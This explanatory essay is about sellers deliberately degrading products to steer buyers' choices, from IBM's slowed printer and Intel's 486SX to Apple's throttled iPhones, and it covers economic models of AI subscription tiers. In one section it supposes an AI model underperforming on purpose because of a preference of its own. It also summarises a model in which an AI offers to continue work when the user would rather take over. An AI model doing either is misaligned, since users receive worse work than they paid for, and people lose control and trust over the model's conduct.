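# Strategic product degradation by AI systems: how lowered quality can steer user choices

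## Products made worse on purpose

Strategic product degradation is the deliberate lowering of a product's quality to change what people choose. A seller may want customers to buy a more expensive model, use less of a costly service, or go elsewhere. Economists have described the practice since the nineteenth century, nearly always assuming a human seller. Software now makes many of the adjustments to products, and AI systems write a growing share of that software, so an AI system could in principle degrade products in the same way.

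The standard example is the LaserPrinter E, which IBM introduced in 1990 as a cheaper companion to its LaserPrinter. According to *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997), the two machines were identical except that the E printed 5 pages a minute instead of 10, because a chip inserted wait states, short pauses in which the printer did nothing. *Damaged goods* (2017), a lecturer's blog post from the University of Groningen, credits the American PC Magazine with discovering that IBM had built a few extra chips into the cheaper machine to slow it down. *Damaged Durable Goods* (Hahn, 2002) attributes the slowing to firmware (the software built into a device) and adds that the slow printer clearly cost more to make than the fast one.

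The launch coverage doesn't fully match this account. Tech Monitor reported that the E sold for $1,500 and used a five-page-a-minute engine from Okidata, which suggests a different mechanism inside. But Tech Monitor also described the E's graphics and paper handling as identical to the LaserPrinter's, and said buyers could convert the E into the ten-page model. Conversion makes most sense if the E already contained the faster mechanism, so the later account is probably essentially right.

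IBM probably offered the slow machine so that it could sell to households while still giving offices a reason to pay more for the fast one. Offices that print all day will pay extra for speed, unlike households that print a letter a week. If IBM had sold the fast machine at the household price, offices would have bought it at that price too.

Intel did something similar with a processor in 1991. Its 486DX chip contained a floating-point unit, a circuit that speeds up arithmetic with fractions and very large numbers. Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, pointed out that Intel was making three products from essentially the same die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits: the full 486DX at $588, the 486SX with its floating-point unit disabled at $258, and the 487SX, a full-function upgrade for 486SX owners, at $799. He called the scheme "blatantly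 avaricious". A buyer who chose the 486SX and later bought the upgrade paid $1,057, which was $469 more than the price of the 486DX.

The idea is much older than electronics. In 1849, the French engineer and economist Jules Dupuit wrote about railway companies that carried third-class passengers in open carriages with wooden benches. A roof would have cost a few thousand francs, but Dupuit believed the companies left it off to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling in third, not to save money. Varian quotes the passage, in which Dupuit says the companies bore poor passengers no ill will and made them uncomfortable only "to frighten the rich". He thought the companies gave first-class passengers luxuries for the same reason that they denied third-class passengers necessities.

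### Versioning, damaged goods and crippleware

*Versioning* means selling one product in several qualities at several prices, so that buyers sort themselves by what they will pay. The seller does not need to know who is rich or impatient, because the choice reveals it. For example, publishers sell a hardback first to readers who will pay more to avoid waiting, then release a paperback months later at a much lower price, although Varian notes that a paperback binding costs only slightly less to produce.

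A *damaged good* is a version of a product that the seller has made worse on purpose, although doing so saves nothing or even costs extra. Most versioning does not involve this kind of sabotage. The term comes from *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996). The cost condition rules out the innocent explanation that the worse version sells for less because it costs less to make. McAfee (2007) argues in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that if the two versions cost the same to make, a competitive market would supply only the good one. A seller who offers the worse version at a discount must then be practising price discrimination, that is, charging customers different prices for reasons other than cost. IBM's printer clearly meets the definition. Dupuit's carriage is a borderline case, since leaving off the roof saved a little, but far too little to be the reason for doing it.

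The damage can be very slight. McAfee describes two DVD players that Sharp sold in the United States. Only the more expensive one officially played discs in the European format, but the cheaper one could play them too. Sharp had hidden the necessary button under a plastic cover on the cheaper player's remote control, and enthusiasts restored the function by cutting a hole in the cover.

*Crippleware* is software or hardware sold with features that are present but switched off until the buyer pays. A familiar example is a trial program that cannot print or save files. The University of Groningen post describes two Tesla models, sold as 60 and 75 kilowatt-hours, that had the same battery, with software limiting the capacity of the cheaper one. During an evacuation in Florida in 2017, owners of the cheaper car had the full 75 kilowatt-hours, apparently because Tesla had lifted the limit remotely.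 When a restriction is in software, the seller can impose, relax or tighten it after the sale, which IBM could not do with a chip soldered into a printer.

Sellers can degrade a product openly. IBM advertised its slow printer as slow, so customers could compare the two speeds accurately, but they did not learn why it was slower. Windows NT Workstation, a Microsoft operating system of the 1990s, is a similar case. Varian reports that it cost about $260 and accepted 10 simultaneous connections when it acted as a web server, while the server edition cost $730 or more and accepted hundreds. It took an outside analysis by O'Reilly Software to establish that the two were essentially the same program. In *covert degradation*, the seller lowers quality without telling the people affected, so they have a false idea of the quality as well as its cause.

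A damaged good is not always bad for buyers. Without IBM's slow printer, some households might have had no IBM laser printer at all, and Deneckere and McAfee showed that a damaged version can leave the seller and all the buyers better off. According to Hahn, damaging a product is profitable, roughly, only when the customers who value it most suffer much more from the damage than other customers do.

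### Poor quality with other causes

Low quality by itself proves very little about intent, since a product may be plain simply because it is sold at a low price. One Victorian commentator, in a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, condemned the practice of making twenty third-class passengers suffer in the hope of driving two of them into a more expensive carriage. But the commentator did not join the outcry against third-class trains in general. Third class was certainly less comfortable than first, the commentator conceded, but was the gap in comfort any wider than the gap in fares?

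A product built more cheaply can look like one damaged on purpose, as the later history of Intel's 486SX illustrates. The early chips had the same die size as the 486DX, but *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, an article on the computing-history site OS/2 Museum, dates the end of that arrangement to about late 1992. From then on, Intel made the SX to a separate design without the floating-point unit. A buyer in 1993 got much the same chip as a buyer in 1991, but Intel no longer had to make the silicon for the missing function.

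The 486SX is one of the two most famous damaged goods, but some of the early chips may have been faulty already. Florida State University's *Intel 486SX Microprocessor* gives the account that many enthusiasts believed, in which the first 486SX chips were 486DX chips that had failed their tests. In that case, Intel damaged nothing and was selling faulty parts it would otherwise have thrown away. OS/2 Museum objects that the dates do not fit. The 486DX was shipping in volume from late 1989 and the 486SX appeared only in mid-1991, so Intel had no SX to make from faulty chips during the first eighteen months or so, when they should have been most common. The site prefers an explanation from someone who claimed to have worked on the chip at Intel, who said that the 486DX had a built-in mechanism for permanently disabling the floating-point unit after production, and that Intel used it on working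 chips. This is plausible and fits the timeline, but Intel never confirmed it.

An engineering trade-off also lowers quality on purpose, but it gives the same user something in return. For example, video-call software blurs the picture on a weak connection to keep the sound from breaking up. Most callers would make the same choice. The useful test is whether the person who bears the loss also gets the benefit, and whether the benefit was possible without the loss.

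Neglect makes products worse unintentionally. The search function on a company's website may return worse results every year because the one employee who understood it has left. But neglect can become deliberate degradation without any visible change in the product. For example, a manager might notice that the failing search sends customers to a paid support line and cancel the repair for that reason.

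Experiments can help show whether a company is making a product worse on purpose, but they seldom settle the question. Several consultants had told McAfee that Federal Express held back parcels sent by its slower service so that customers would not rely on the cheaper option arriving early. In March 2006 McAfee sent next-day and second-day parcels together from Pasadena, California, to four destinations. By McAfee's account, one second-day parcel arrived a day early, while the other three sat for a day in a Los Angeles facility and then travelled in a single day. McAfee concluded that the company was not holding back every slow parcel but might be reducing the quality of the slower service somewhat. The test could not establish the motive, because a full aircraft would leave the same tracking record as a deliberate delay.

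### Software that adjusts products

Each of these sellers had to decide how to make its product worse. Someone at IBM specified a chip, and someone at Sharp designed a plastic cover. Much of product design is now left to *optimizers*, systems that adjust what they control to raise a score, called the *objective*. For example, a program that picks headlines for a news site to get the most clicks is an optimizer, and clicks are its objective. It can do this just by changing headlines and counting clicks, without understanding the news or why one headline does better than another.

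The simplest way to optimize a product is the A/B test. A company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen groups of users, compares a measure such as sales or subscriptions, keeps the version that scored higher, and repeats the process with a new variation. Large online services run such tests continuously. Other systems skip separate rounds of testing and constantly adjust how fast a service responds, how much each customer may use, or the order of search results. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can also write, rewrite or remove features, while an ordinary tuning program can only adjust the settings its designers gave it.

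Many of those ways to adjust quality exist because sellers wanted them. Varian advised makers of information goods to design for the most demanding customers first, then downgrade the product for everyone else, and to build it in modules so that features would be easy to remove. He also saw an advantage in controlling the software through which customers view the product, since that makes it easier to lower quality for some of them. The operator of a modern online service has this control almost completely, because the service runs on the operator's machines. The operator can slow it for one customer in the afternoon and restore it by evening.

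Products can be degraded without anyone intending it. Odlyzko (2003), in *Privacy, Economics, and Price Discrimination on the Internet*, observed that enterprises mostly improve their position through small changes that each seem sensible locally, and that the pattern they form is visible only from a broader view. In Odlyzko's account, nineteenth-century railway managers setting freight rates and, later, American college administrators setting tuition were not aiming at price discrimination, but it grew as they did what seemed best for their institutions. These examples concern prices, and Odlyzko infers the managers' motives from the pattern of their decisions. The reasoning still extends fairly easily to quality, and it applies more strongly to a program that makes thousands of small changes without any information about the overall pattern.

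Could such a system lower a product's quality to move people toward some outcome, and on whose behalf would it do so? The outcome might be a purchase (as with the printer), a cancelled refund claim, or a switch to another supplier. The product might also be the AI system itself. An assistant such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is sold for its answers, which can be made worse.

An AI system could degrade a product for three reasons. The owner may instruct it to, in which case the system is carrying out a person's decision. Degradation may also be a by-product of the system's objective, as when a system told only to increase upgrades learns that a slower free version increases them. Or the model may have a preference of its own, acquired in training, that leads it to do worse work when doing so brings about a result it favours.

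All three could look the same to the customer: a service that has become slower, or an answer that is worse than it could have been. But they would leave different evidence. An instruction may survive in a message or a configuration file. A by-product may leave only a record of tests and the measure that decided them, with no written proposal to make the product worse. A preference of the model would have to be inferred from its behaviour across many situations, including some in which its owner had nothing to gain from poor work.

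## When a seller profits from damaging its own product

Economists usually explain damaged goods with a model of one seller and two kinds of buyer. Suppose a company sells photo-editing software to a wedding photographer and a hobbyist. The full program is worth 100 to the photographer and 40 to the hobbyist, and an extra copy costs the company nothing. The company knows these values but cannot tell which customer is which, so it has to offer both the same choices. Each buyer wants at most one copy, cannot resell it, and knows what every version is worth to them.

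If the company sells only the full program, it should charge either 100 or 40. At 100, only the photographer buys, and the company earns 100. At 40, both buy, and it earns 80. The company therefore charges 100.

Suppose the company also offers a damaged version without batch editing, the feature that applies one correction to hundreds of photos at once. The photographer badly needs that feature and values the damaged version at only 50, while the hobbyist hardly misses it and values that version at 35.

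Two conditions limit what the company can charge. Under the *participation constraint*, nobody pays more for a version than it is worth to them, so the damaged version can cost at most 35. Under the *self-selection constraint*, each type of buyer must prefer the version meant for that type. The damaged version is worth 50 to the photographer, so buying it for 35 would leave them 15 ahead. The full program must leave them at least 15 ahead too, so it can cost at most 85. The hobbyist will not pay 85 for something worth 40 to them, so each buyer picks the intended version (assuming the photographer chooses the full program when the two deals are equally good).

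The company now earns 120 instead of 100. The photographer pays 15 less than before for the same program. The hobbyist pays what the damaged version is worth to them, so they are no worse off. Economists call the photographer's 15 an *information rent*, a gain the seller must leave to a buyer because it doesn't know how much that buyer would pay.

Different numbers give very different results. The table compares this example (Case A) with two others. Total welfare is the company's profit plus whatever the buyers gain beyond the price they pay.

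| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of full program (photographer / hobbyist) | 100 / 40 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 60 |
| Value of damaged version (photographer / hobbyist) | 50 / 35 | 50 / 20 | 55 / 50 |
| Best profit from the full program alone | 100 | 100 | 120 |
| Prices with both on sale (full / damaged) | 85 / 35 | 70 / 20 | 95 / 50 |
| Profit with both on sale | 120 | 90 | 145 |
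| Does damaging pay? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect on the photographer | Gains 15 | None, as the company does not do it | Loses 35 |
| Effect on total welfare | Rises by 35 | None | Falls by 10 |

In Case B the damaged version works only on alternate days, which halves its value to both buyers. The hobbyist will pay 20 for it. At that price the photographer could buy it and come out 30 ahead, so the company would have to cut the price of the full program to 70. It would gain 20 from the hobbyist and lose 30 on the photographer.

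In Case C the hobbyist values the full program more, at 60. Without a damaged version, the company does best to sell the full program to both buyers at 60, which leaves the photographer 40 ahead. Adding a version without batch editing lets the company charge the hobbyist 50 for that version and the photographer 95 for the full program. The company gains 25, but the photographer loses 35. The net loss of 10 is the value the hobbyist would have got from batch editing.

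### Why the damage must hurt keen buyers more

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Suppose the full product is worth F to the keen buyer, and the damaged version is worth D to the keen buyer and d to the casual buyer. The seller can charge d for the damaged version and F − (D − d) for the full product, so it earns F − D + 2d. Selling only to the keen buyer would earn F. Adding the damaged version therefore pays only if 2d is greater than D, meaning the casual buyer values it more than half as much as the keen buyer does. The casual buyer values it 70 percent as much in Case A, but only 40 percent as much in Case B.

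The threshold is one half because there is one buyer of each type. In Hahn's version of the model, which has no production cost, the threshold equals the share of buyers who are keen. If nine customers in ten were photographers, the damaged version would have to be worth more than nine-tenths as much to a hobbyist as to a photographer. Otherwise the company would lose at least as much from giving nine photographers a discount as it would gain from selling to one hobbyist.

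A seller can often choose how much to damage its product. Varian describes a seller that starts its cheap version at the quality casual buyers ideally want, then lowers it gradually. The first small cut loses almost no income from casual buyers, because they barely value the last bit of quality. Keen buyers value it more, so the cut makes the cheap version less tempting to them and lets the seller raise the price of the better version. The seller keeps cutting until a further cut would gain no more income from keen buyers than it would lose from casual ones.

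McAfee worked out exactly when damaging a product raises profit in a market with many buyers who value it differently. If production costs nothing, damage raises profit when the fraction of the product's value that survives falls as buyers' valuations rise, for valuations near the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. In Case A, half the value survives for the photographer and 87.5 percent for the hobbyist. If production has a cost, the seller subtracts it from the values of both the full and damaged versions before calculating the fraction.

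Damage that lowers the product's value by the same proportion for every buyer is therefore never profitable. Most earlier models of quality, starting with one that Mussa and Rosen published in 1978, assumed this proportional difference, so they could not explain damaged goods. Damage that lowers the value by the same fixed amount for everyone is not profitable either. If the missing feature were worth 30 to both the photographer and the hobbyist in Case A, the company could charge only 40 for the full program and 10 for the damaged one, earning 50 in total.

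In McAfee's model, a slight fall in the surviving fraction is enough to make damage profitable, because there are always buyers who value the product at just under the full price. With only two buyers, there is a gap between their valuations, so the fall must be larger. If the hobbyist in Case A valued the damaged version at 22, then 55 percent of the value would survive for the hobbyist and 50 percent for the photographer, but the company would still earn only 94, less than it earns without the damaged version.

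McAfee also described the ideal damage for a seller, which would take nothing from casual buyers but make the cheap version worth no more to keen buyers than to casual ones. If the cheaper program in Case A were worth 40 to both customers, the company could charge 40 and 100, just as if it could tell them apart. The old airline rule that discount passengers had to stay over a Saturday night came close to this ideal. It hardly bothered holidaymakers, but most business travellers wanted to be home by the weekend.

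A seller can also damage a product by attaching a chore to it. McAfee treats a discount coupon as a damaged version of the product because the buyer has to spend time finding the coupon. In this analysis, coupons are profitable when keener buyers gain less from a purchase relative to their wages, which is typical of necessities. McAfee notes that American shops often offer coupons on milk and paper towels, though this is a casual observation, not a test.

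*When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (Anderson and Dana, 2009) gives a more general condition that also covers versions with different production costs. It defines surplus as the buyer's valuation minus the cost of production. Offering both versions is profitable if and only if upgrading from the worse version to the better one increases the surplus by a larger percentage for buyers with a higher willingness to pay. In Case A, the upgrade increases the surplus by 100 percent for the photographer and by about 14 percent for the hobbyist. In Case B, it increases the surplus by 100 percent for both.

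A second version is much easier to profit from if it costs less to make. Suppose a full product is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to another, and costs 30 to make. A plain version is worth half as much to each buyer and costs nothing to make. Selling both versions earns 80, compared with 70 from the full product alone. But if the full product also cost nothing to make, selling both would earn 110, compared with 120 from the full product alone. Ordinary budget versions should therefore be much more common than damaged goods.

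Anderson and Dana wanted to explain why so many firms sell only one version, even though the standard theory implied that they should always sell several. They argue that technology limits how good the best version can be, so a firm that wants a second version often has to make a worse one. In their 2005 draft, they add that firms usually have many more ways to lower quality than to raise it. For example, firms can disable features, delay delivery or impose restrictions.

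*When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* gives a simpler rule for a monopolist that already has a product. Adding a worse version raises profit if the seller would choose to serve more of the market with that version alone than with the good version alone. In Case A, the company would sell the full program to one buyer but the damaged version to both, so the rule correctly predicts that damage is profitable. The rule does not settle Case C, where the company would sell to both buyers with either version alone.

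### Who gains and who loses

Case A is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The photographer benefits from the damaged version without buying it, because the option of buying it forces the company to cut the price of the full program. The company could spend up to 20 on the damage and still gain, which helps explain how a slow printer that cost more to build could have been profitable for IBM.

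Everyone gains in Case A because the hobbyist would otherwise buy nothing. Varian reports that Deneckere and McAfee found a Pareto improvement easy to achieve when there are two groups and the seller would serve only the keener one without the damaged version. With many groups, the conditions are much stricter. That makes sense because some people in the middle may already have been buying the full product, and the damaged version may push them down to it.

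In Case C both customers were already buying the full program, so the damage brings in no new customers and only destroys value. Hahn mentions this situation in a footnote but sets it aside as uninteresting, saying that a seller would damage its product only under very strict conditions. It's the more worrying case for customers, though, because the company takes a working feature away from the hobbyist in order to charge the photographer more.

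Varian suggests that versioning probably raises total welfare if it serves a market that would otherwise go unserved, and lowers welfare if it doesn't. By this test, a ban on damaged versions would do harm in Case A and good in Case C. Varian's formal model is slightly more favorable to versioning. A seller limited to one version may give everyone the modest quality that suits casual buyers, so adding a better version benefits keen buyers even though everyone was already buying.

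These models assume a single seller, but competition doesn't necessarily remove a seller's motive to degrade its own product. *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (Johnson and Myatt, 2002) examines how an established firm responds when a rival enters with a low-quality product. Sometimes the firm launches a "fighting brand", a cheap version meant to compete with the newcomer. Johnson and Myatt count IBM's slow printer and Intel's 486SX as fighting brands, launched in response to Hewlett-Packard and AMD respectively. IBM had good reason not to give its best customers a cheaper alternative, but once Hewlett-Packard sold a cheap printer, those customers had one anyway, so IBM had less to lose by offering its own.

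In other cases the established firm drops its cheap products, as the computer maker DEC did when it left the home market in 1996. In Johnson and Myatt's model, the firm responds to a rival by adding a worse version of its product, called a fighting brand, only if marginal revenue, the extra income from selling one more unit, rises over some range of sales. This can happen when buyers form separate groups, such as homes and offices. If marginal revenue always falls as sales grow, the firm tends to drop the worse versions it already sells.

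### Products that last

Buyers of a durable product can also wait for the price to fall. Once a seller has sold to its keenest customers, it will want to cut the price to reach everyone else. Keen customers can predict this, so they will not pay as much at the start. The economist Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972. In a 2006 paper in the RAND Journal of Economics, Hahn showed that a damaged version of the product can help the seller overcome it.

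Suppose a company makes a camera that lasts two years and costs 30 to produce. Each year of use is worth 100 to a photographer and 40 to a hobbyist. If the company could promise never to cut the price, it would charge the photographer 200 and earn 170. But in the second year it will want to sell a camera to the hobbyist for 40. The photographer could wait, pay 40 for a year's use worth 100, and gain 60. The company can therefore charge the photographer only 140 in the first year. Its total profit from both sales is 120.

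Suppose the company introduces a damaged camera that costs the same to make but is worth only 40 a year to the photographer and 16 to the hobbyist. The hobbyist buys it immediately for 32. A year later, the hobbyist would pay only 24 to replace it with the full camera, which is less than the full camera costs to make, so the company has no reason to cut the full camera's price. The photographer can therefore no longer gain by waiting. Their best alternative is the damaged camera, which is worth 48 more to them than its price, so the company can charge 152 for the full one. Its profit rises to 124.

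This damaged camera keeps the same fraction of its value for both buyers, so it could not be profitable in McAfee's model. It is profitable here only because it stops the company from undercutting its own price later. The photographer loses 12, and total welfare falls by 8 because the hobbyist gets two years with a poor camera instead of one year with a good one. Hahn concluded that sellers have more reason to damage durable products than other products, and that damaging durable products is less likely to benefit society.

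In Hahn's model, damaging a product is never profitable if copies cost almost nothing to make, as with software. Buyers know that the seller will always want to sell the full version later to people who bought the damaged one. *Damaged durable goods, upgrades, and the coase conjecture* (2018) supports this result, finding that damage works as a commitment only if existing owners cannot return to the market. Damaged software is still common. Hahn suggests that switching to a new version may be costly for users, or that companies have other reasons to damage software, such as wanting more people on the same system.

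Renting avoids the problem, because a customer who pays by the month never owns a product that the seller might later undercut. In Hahn's model, renting gives the same result as a binding promise about future prices. The simple two-buyer model therefore fits an online subscription better than it fits boxed software.

### Models of AI subscriptions

Companies usually sell access to AI systems through several levels of subscription, and two papers from late 2026 analyse how a profit-maximising company would design those levels. On this point, both papers derive what a company would do under certain assumptions, and neither measures what any company has done.

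In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) considers a provider whose AI products differ in autonomy (the share of a task that the AI may carry out itself) and in the richness of their interfaces (tools such as activity logs and approval controls). Users differ in how much they gain from delegating work. Caro-Burnett calls this their readiness, and the provider cannot observe it.

The AI also knows better than the user or the provider how reliable it will be on a particular task. After the user chooses a product, the AI either stops or offers to continue with the remaining work. The user then decides how much to hand over, up to the product's limit. Caro-Burnett assumes that the AI values doing the work well but gives no weight to what the user loses by giving up control. The AI therefore sometimes offers to continue when a user who knew its reliability would rather take over.

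Under some assumptions about how readiness and reliability vary, a provider profits most by giving readier users more autonomy and richer interfaces. The least ready users may get only a basic product. The provider sets these limits partly because of the self-selection constraint. If it allowed more autonomy in a cheap product, readier users would find that product more tempting, and the provider would have to charge them less for the advanced one.

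The effect is easiest to see when the AI is so reliable that it always offers to continue and its errors are negligible. A user of readiness x then gains x − 1 from handing over a whole task. The provider, however, makes its decisions as if the gain were only

x − 1 − (1 − G(x)) / g(x),

where G(x) is the share of users less ready than x and g(x) is the density of users at x. The last term reflects the discounts that readier users would have to receive. If readiness varies evenly from 2 to 3, a user at 2.5 gains 1.5 from full delegation, but the provider counts only 1. A user at 2 gains 1, but the provider counts nothing and leaves that user with the basic product. For the user at 3 there is nothing to subtract, so this user gets as much autonomy as they would if the provider could see everyone's readiness.

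Such limits are not always damage in the strict sense. In this model, autonomy costs the provider money, including for engineering, monitoring and legal liability, so the provider would sometimes limit it just to control costs. Caro-Burnett argues that the provider may limit autonomy more than its costs justify, even when more autonomy is feasible and legal. He compares the motive for doing so with the one Deneckere and McAfee described.

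Caro-Burnett also scored 35 AI products and deployments from May 2026, with help from ChatGPT. Autonomy and interface richness correlated at 0.55 across all of them and at 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. This fits the model, but a simpler explanation is that people need more tools to supervise an AI that does more on its own. The scores don't show whether providers limited cheap products to protect the price of expensive ones.

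Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, add advertising. They model a platform with no competitors that chooses the quality of responses, the amount of advertising and the price for each plan. Users differ only in how much they value quality, which the model represents by a number θ, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The value a user gets from a plan is

θ × q × (1 − δα),

where q is the quality the platform supplies, α is the amount of advertising from 0 to 1, and δ is the fraction of quality that the heaviest advertising destroys. Advertising might do this by biasing a recommendation, or by making users reluctant to share information that the assistant needs. Ji and colleagues also assume that better responses make the advertising more valuable.

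The platform holds back quality even without advertising. In the main version of the model, total welfare would be highest if each user received quality equal to θ. A platform that relies on subscriptions supplies only 2θ − 1, and supplies nothing to users with θ below 0.5. A user with θ = 0.75 therefore gets a quality of 0.5 instead of the optimal 0.75.

Advertising extends the service to more people but makes some existing plans worse. In one of the paper's examples, heavy advertising destroys 60 percent of quality. Users below 0.25 get no useful service. Users between 0.25 and about 0.67 get the plans with the most advertising, and they are all better off than they would be on a platform that has only subscriptions. Users between about 0.67 and 0.85 see less advertising but are worse off, because their plans are worse than the ones they would have had without advertising.

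The remaining users see no advertisements and get the same quality as before, but they are also worse off because the platform can charge them more. The plans just below theirs have become worse, so they are less willing to switch down. In this example, a user at 0.9 pays about 0.60 instead of 0.56, or roughly 7 percent more. The photographer in Case C also paid more for an unchanged program after the company made the alternative worse.

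Before counting advertising, the platform loses no money by making a plan worse for users below 0.5, because the extra it can charge users above them at least makes up for what the plan's own users will no longer pay. But better service also brings in more advertising income, so the platform still has a reason to offer some users below 0.5 useful quality.

In this model, advertising always raises total welfare, which includes the platform's profit, but it can leave users as a group better or worse off. Limiting advertising sometimes helps them more than banning it. In one example, the total gain to users was 0.032 with unlimited advertising, 0.042 with a ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of the maximum. The cap kept some of the income that paid for useful service while reducing the harm from advertising.

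Ji and colleagues point to OpenAI, which introduced advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages each day. This shows that a real company sets advertising, usage limits and prices together, but it is not evidence that OpenAI made one plan worse to protect the price of another. They also suggest a way to look for the effect. If advertising becomes more profitable while costs and capabilities stay the same, plans with some advertising should get cheaper and ad-free plans more expensive. That would be difficult to test now because costs and capabilities are changing so quickly.

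## When a worse product steers people instead of sorting them

The standard models of damaged goods assume that each buyer knows what every version is worth to them. The photographer who turns down the program without batch editing, for example, knows what is missing. A seller who secretly lowers quality breaks that assumption, and the buyer's choice is then based partly on a mistake the seller caused.

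*Steering* means changing which option people choose by changing the options or how they are presented. Every damaged good does this to some extent, since some offices presumably bought IBM's fast printer because the cheap one was slow. Four questions help to separate an ordinary cheap version from something more troubling:

1. Could the user have had better quality at no greater cost to the seller?
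2. Did the seller lower the quality because of its effect on what people choose?
3. Did the seller tell the people affected?
4. Who gained, and who lost?

A seller steers people by degradation if it could have supplied better quality at no greater cost but held it back to change what they chose. If it also hid this from them, the degradation is covert. This is steering no matter who gains, though who gains matters a great deal to whether anyone should object. A damaged version can sometimes leave everybody better off, as with the photographer and the hobbyist.

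*Counterfactual quality* is the quality a user would have received, at no greater cost to the seller, if the seller had not lowered it. Cost here means the cost of providing the product. It excludes the profit the seller would give up by providing a better one, because otherwise any profitable degradation would count as too expensive to avoid.

Motive is harder to establish than cost. One test is whether the seller would still have lowered the quality if doing so had changed nobody's choice. In that case, Dupuit's railway companies would have had little reason to leave third-class carriages without a roof, but video-call software would still blur the picture on a weak connection because that keeps the sound working. The test does not depend on what anyone was thinking, so it also works for a program that adjusts a product automatically.

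IBM slowed its printer to protect sales of the better model, even though the higher speed would have cost IBM nothing extra. This was open steering because IBM advertised the lower speed.

Secrecy matters because a buyer who does not know why a product is poor cannot choose the right remedy. Suppose a worn battery has made a phone slow, and the owner would pay up to 200 euros to have a fast phone again. A new battery costs 80 euros. A new phone costs 190 after trade-in and, for simplicity, has no other advantages. An owner who knows the cause buys the battery and ends up 120 euros ahead, while one who blames the processor buys the phone and ends up only 10 euros ahead.

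The mistake costs that owner 110 euros, and they may never notice it, because the new phone is fast and was worth the money. The seller's records would show a satisfied customer. IBM's customers did not know why their printer was slow either, but for most of them, knowing would probably have made no difference. Hiding the cause does the most harm when knowing it would lead people to a cheap repair or a better alternative.

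### Apple's slowed iPhones

Apple's slowing of iPhones with worn batteries is hard to judge because the company had a real engineering reason for it but could also have sold more phones as a result. As a lithium-ion battery ages, it becomes less able to deliver sudden bursts of power. If the processor draws too much at once, the voltage drops below what other components need and the phone shuts down. Poole (2018), in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that an iPhone 6s could shut down with 30 percent of its charge left.

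Italy's competition authority inspected Apple's internal documents and announced its conclusions in *Apple and Samsung fined for software updates that have caused serious troubles* (AGCM, 2018). According to its full decision, Apple had known about the shutdowns since at least early 2016, and in an internal email that April, it explained how to answer customers whose iPhone 6s had shut down with more than 10 percent charge remaining. Staff could say that Apple was investigating and advise customers to keep their software up to date.

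In September 2016 Apple released the iPhone 7 with a new operating system, iOS 10, which it also urged owners of older models to install. According to data Apple gave AGCM, repairs for shutdowns and other battery problems on the iPhone 6 and 6s rose from about 2,500 in August to about 12,000 in January 2017. Those figures exclude a batch of faulty batteries that Apple was already replacing for free. AGCM concluded that iOS 10 demanded more power than many worn batteries could supply. Apple blamed normal ageing and the usual rise in support requests after an update, and pointed out that the repairs involved very few of the phones in use.

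Apple responded by releasing iOS 10.2.1 in January 2017. It monitored the phone's temperature, its charge and the battery's impedance, which limits how much current a battery can deliver. When a shutdown looked likely, the software capped the peak performance of some components. Apps could take longer to open and scrolling could become jerky. In severe cases the screen dimmed, the speaker became quieter or the camera flash stopped working. Apple told AGCM that shutdowns among users who had experienced them fell by more than 80 percent on the iPhone 6s and more than 70 percent on the iPhone 6.

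Apple did not mention the new function when it offered the update in January. In February it added that the update improved power management to avoid unexpected shutdowns, but it did not warn that phones might slow down. Owners could postpone an update but not refuse it permanently, and they could not return to an earlier version after installing it. AGCM estimated that an owner who kept postponing would have received about 70 prompts in 16 months.

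### How a benchmark maker exposed the slowdown

Poole's company, Primate Labs, makes Geekbench, a program that measures how fast a processor runs and adds the scores to a public database. In September 2017 some users complained that their iPhones were slow, but the company could not reproduce the problem. In December a Reddit user reported that Apple was slowing phones with weak batteries and that replacing the battery restored their full speed. Poole then plotted about 120,000 scores from the iPhone 6s and iPhone 7, separated by iOS version.

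Under iOS 10.2.0, the scores for the iPhone 6s formed a single peak around the average. Under iOS 10.2.1, a large peak remained there, but four smaller ones appeared at lower scores. The iPhone 7 scores did not change in this way until iOS 11.2. Geekbench (2017) argued that the change between versions was too abrupt for battery wear alone to explain, so Apple had probably added something that limited performance. The separate peaks also support this, since gradual wear would more likely have spread the scores smoothly. In an informal test of four older iPhones with their original batteries, the repair company iFixit measured scores as low as 40 percent of the published figures.

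The scores could not show why Apple had made the change. Geekbench thought it was probably a fix for sudden shutdowns, and objected mainly that Apple had given no notice. It predicted that owners would think "my phone is slow so I should replace it", when they only needed a new battery. In the example above, this mistake costs the owner 110 euros.

Apple confirmed the slowdown that month and apologised on 28 December. In the apology, which Fortune (2017) quoted, it denied ever doing anything to "degrade the user experience to drive customer upgrades". Apple cut the price of a replacement battery in Italy to 29 euros for a year, and later gave a 60-euro credit to customers who had paid full price during 2017. iOS 11.3, released in March 2018, left the limit off until a phone shut down unexpectedly, and then let users switch it off again.

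### Did Apple want people to buy new phones?

Apple could have given these owners something better at little extra cost. It could have explained the slowdown in the update notice, and it could have let them choose between speed and reliability, as it did a year later. Only a new battery would have made the phones both fast and reliable, because a phone with a worn battery risked shutting down at full speed.

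AGCM objected that Apple had chosen the compromise on its customers' behalf. Apple replied that letting people return to an older version of iOS was neither technically possible nor desirable, mainly for security reasons. That may be right, but it does not explain why Apple offered no switch for the new function.

The dispute over motive is about two decisions by Apple, to slow the phones and to say nothing about it. Apple would probably have slowed them even if nobody had bought a new phone as a result. The update may even have delayed some purchases, since a phone that keeps switching off is a strong reason to buy a new one. But Apple could have prevented the shutdowns without keeping the slowdown secret.

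AGCM found that Apple cared a great deal about how soon people replaced their phones. A company document from November 2016 listed the iPhone's life cycle first among the obstacles to a sales target in Italy, and one of the aims was to "compress" it. Minutes from June 2017 describe work with phone carriers on annual upgrade programmes, to counter customers' habit of keeping their phones longer.

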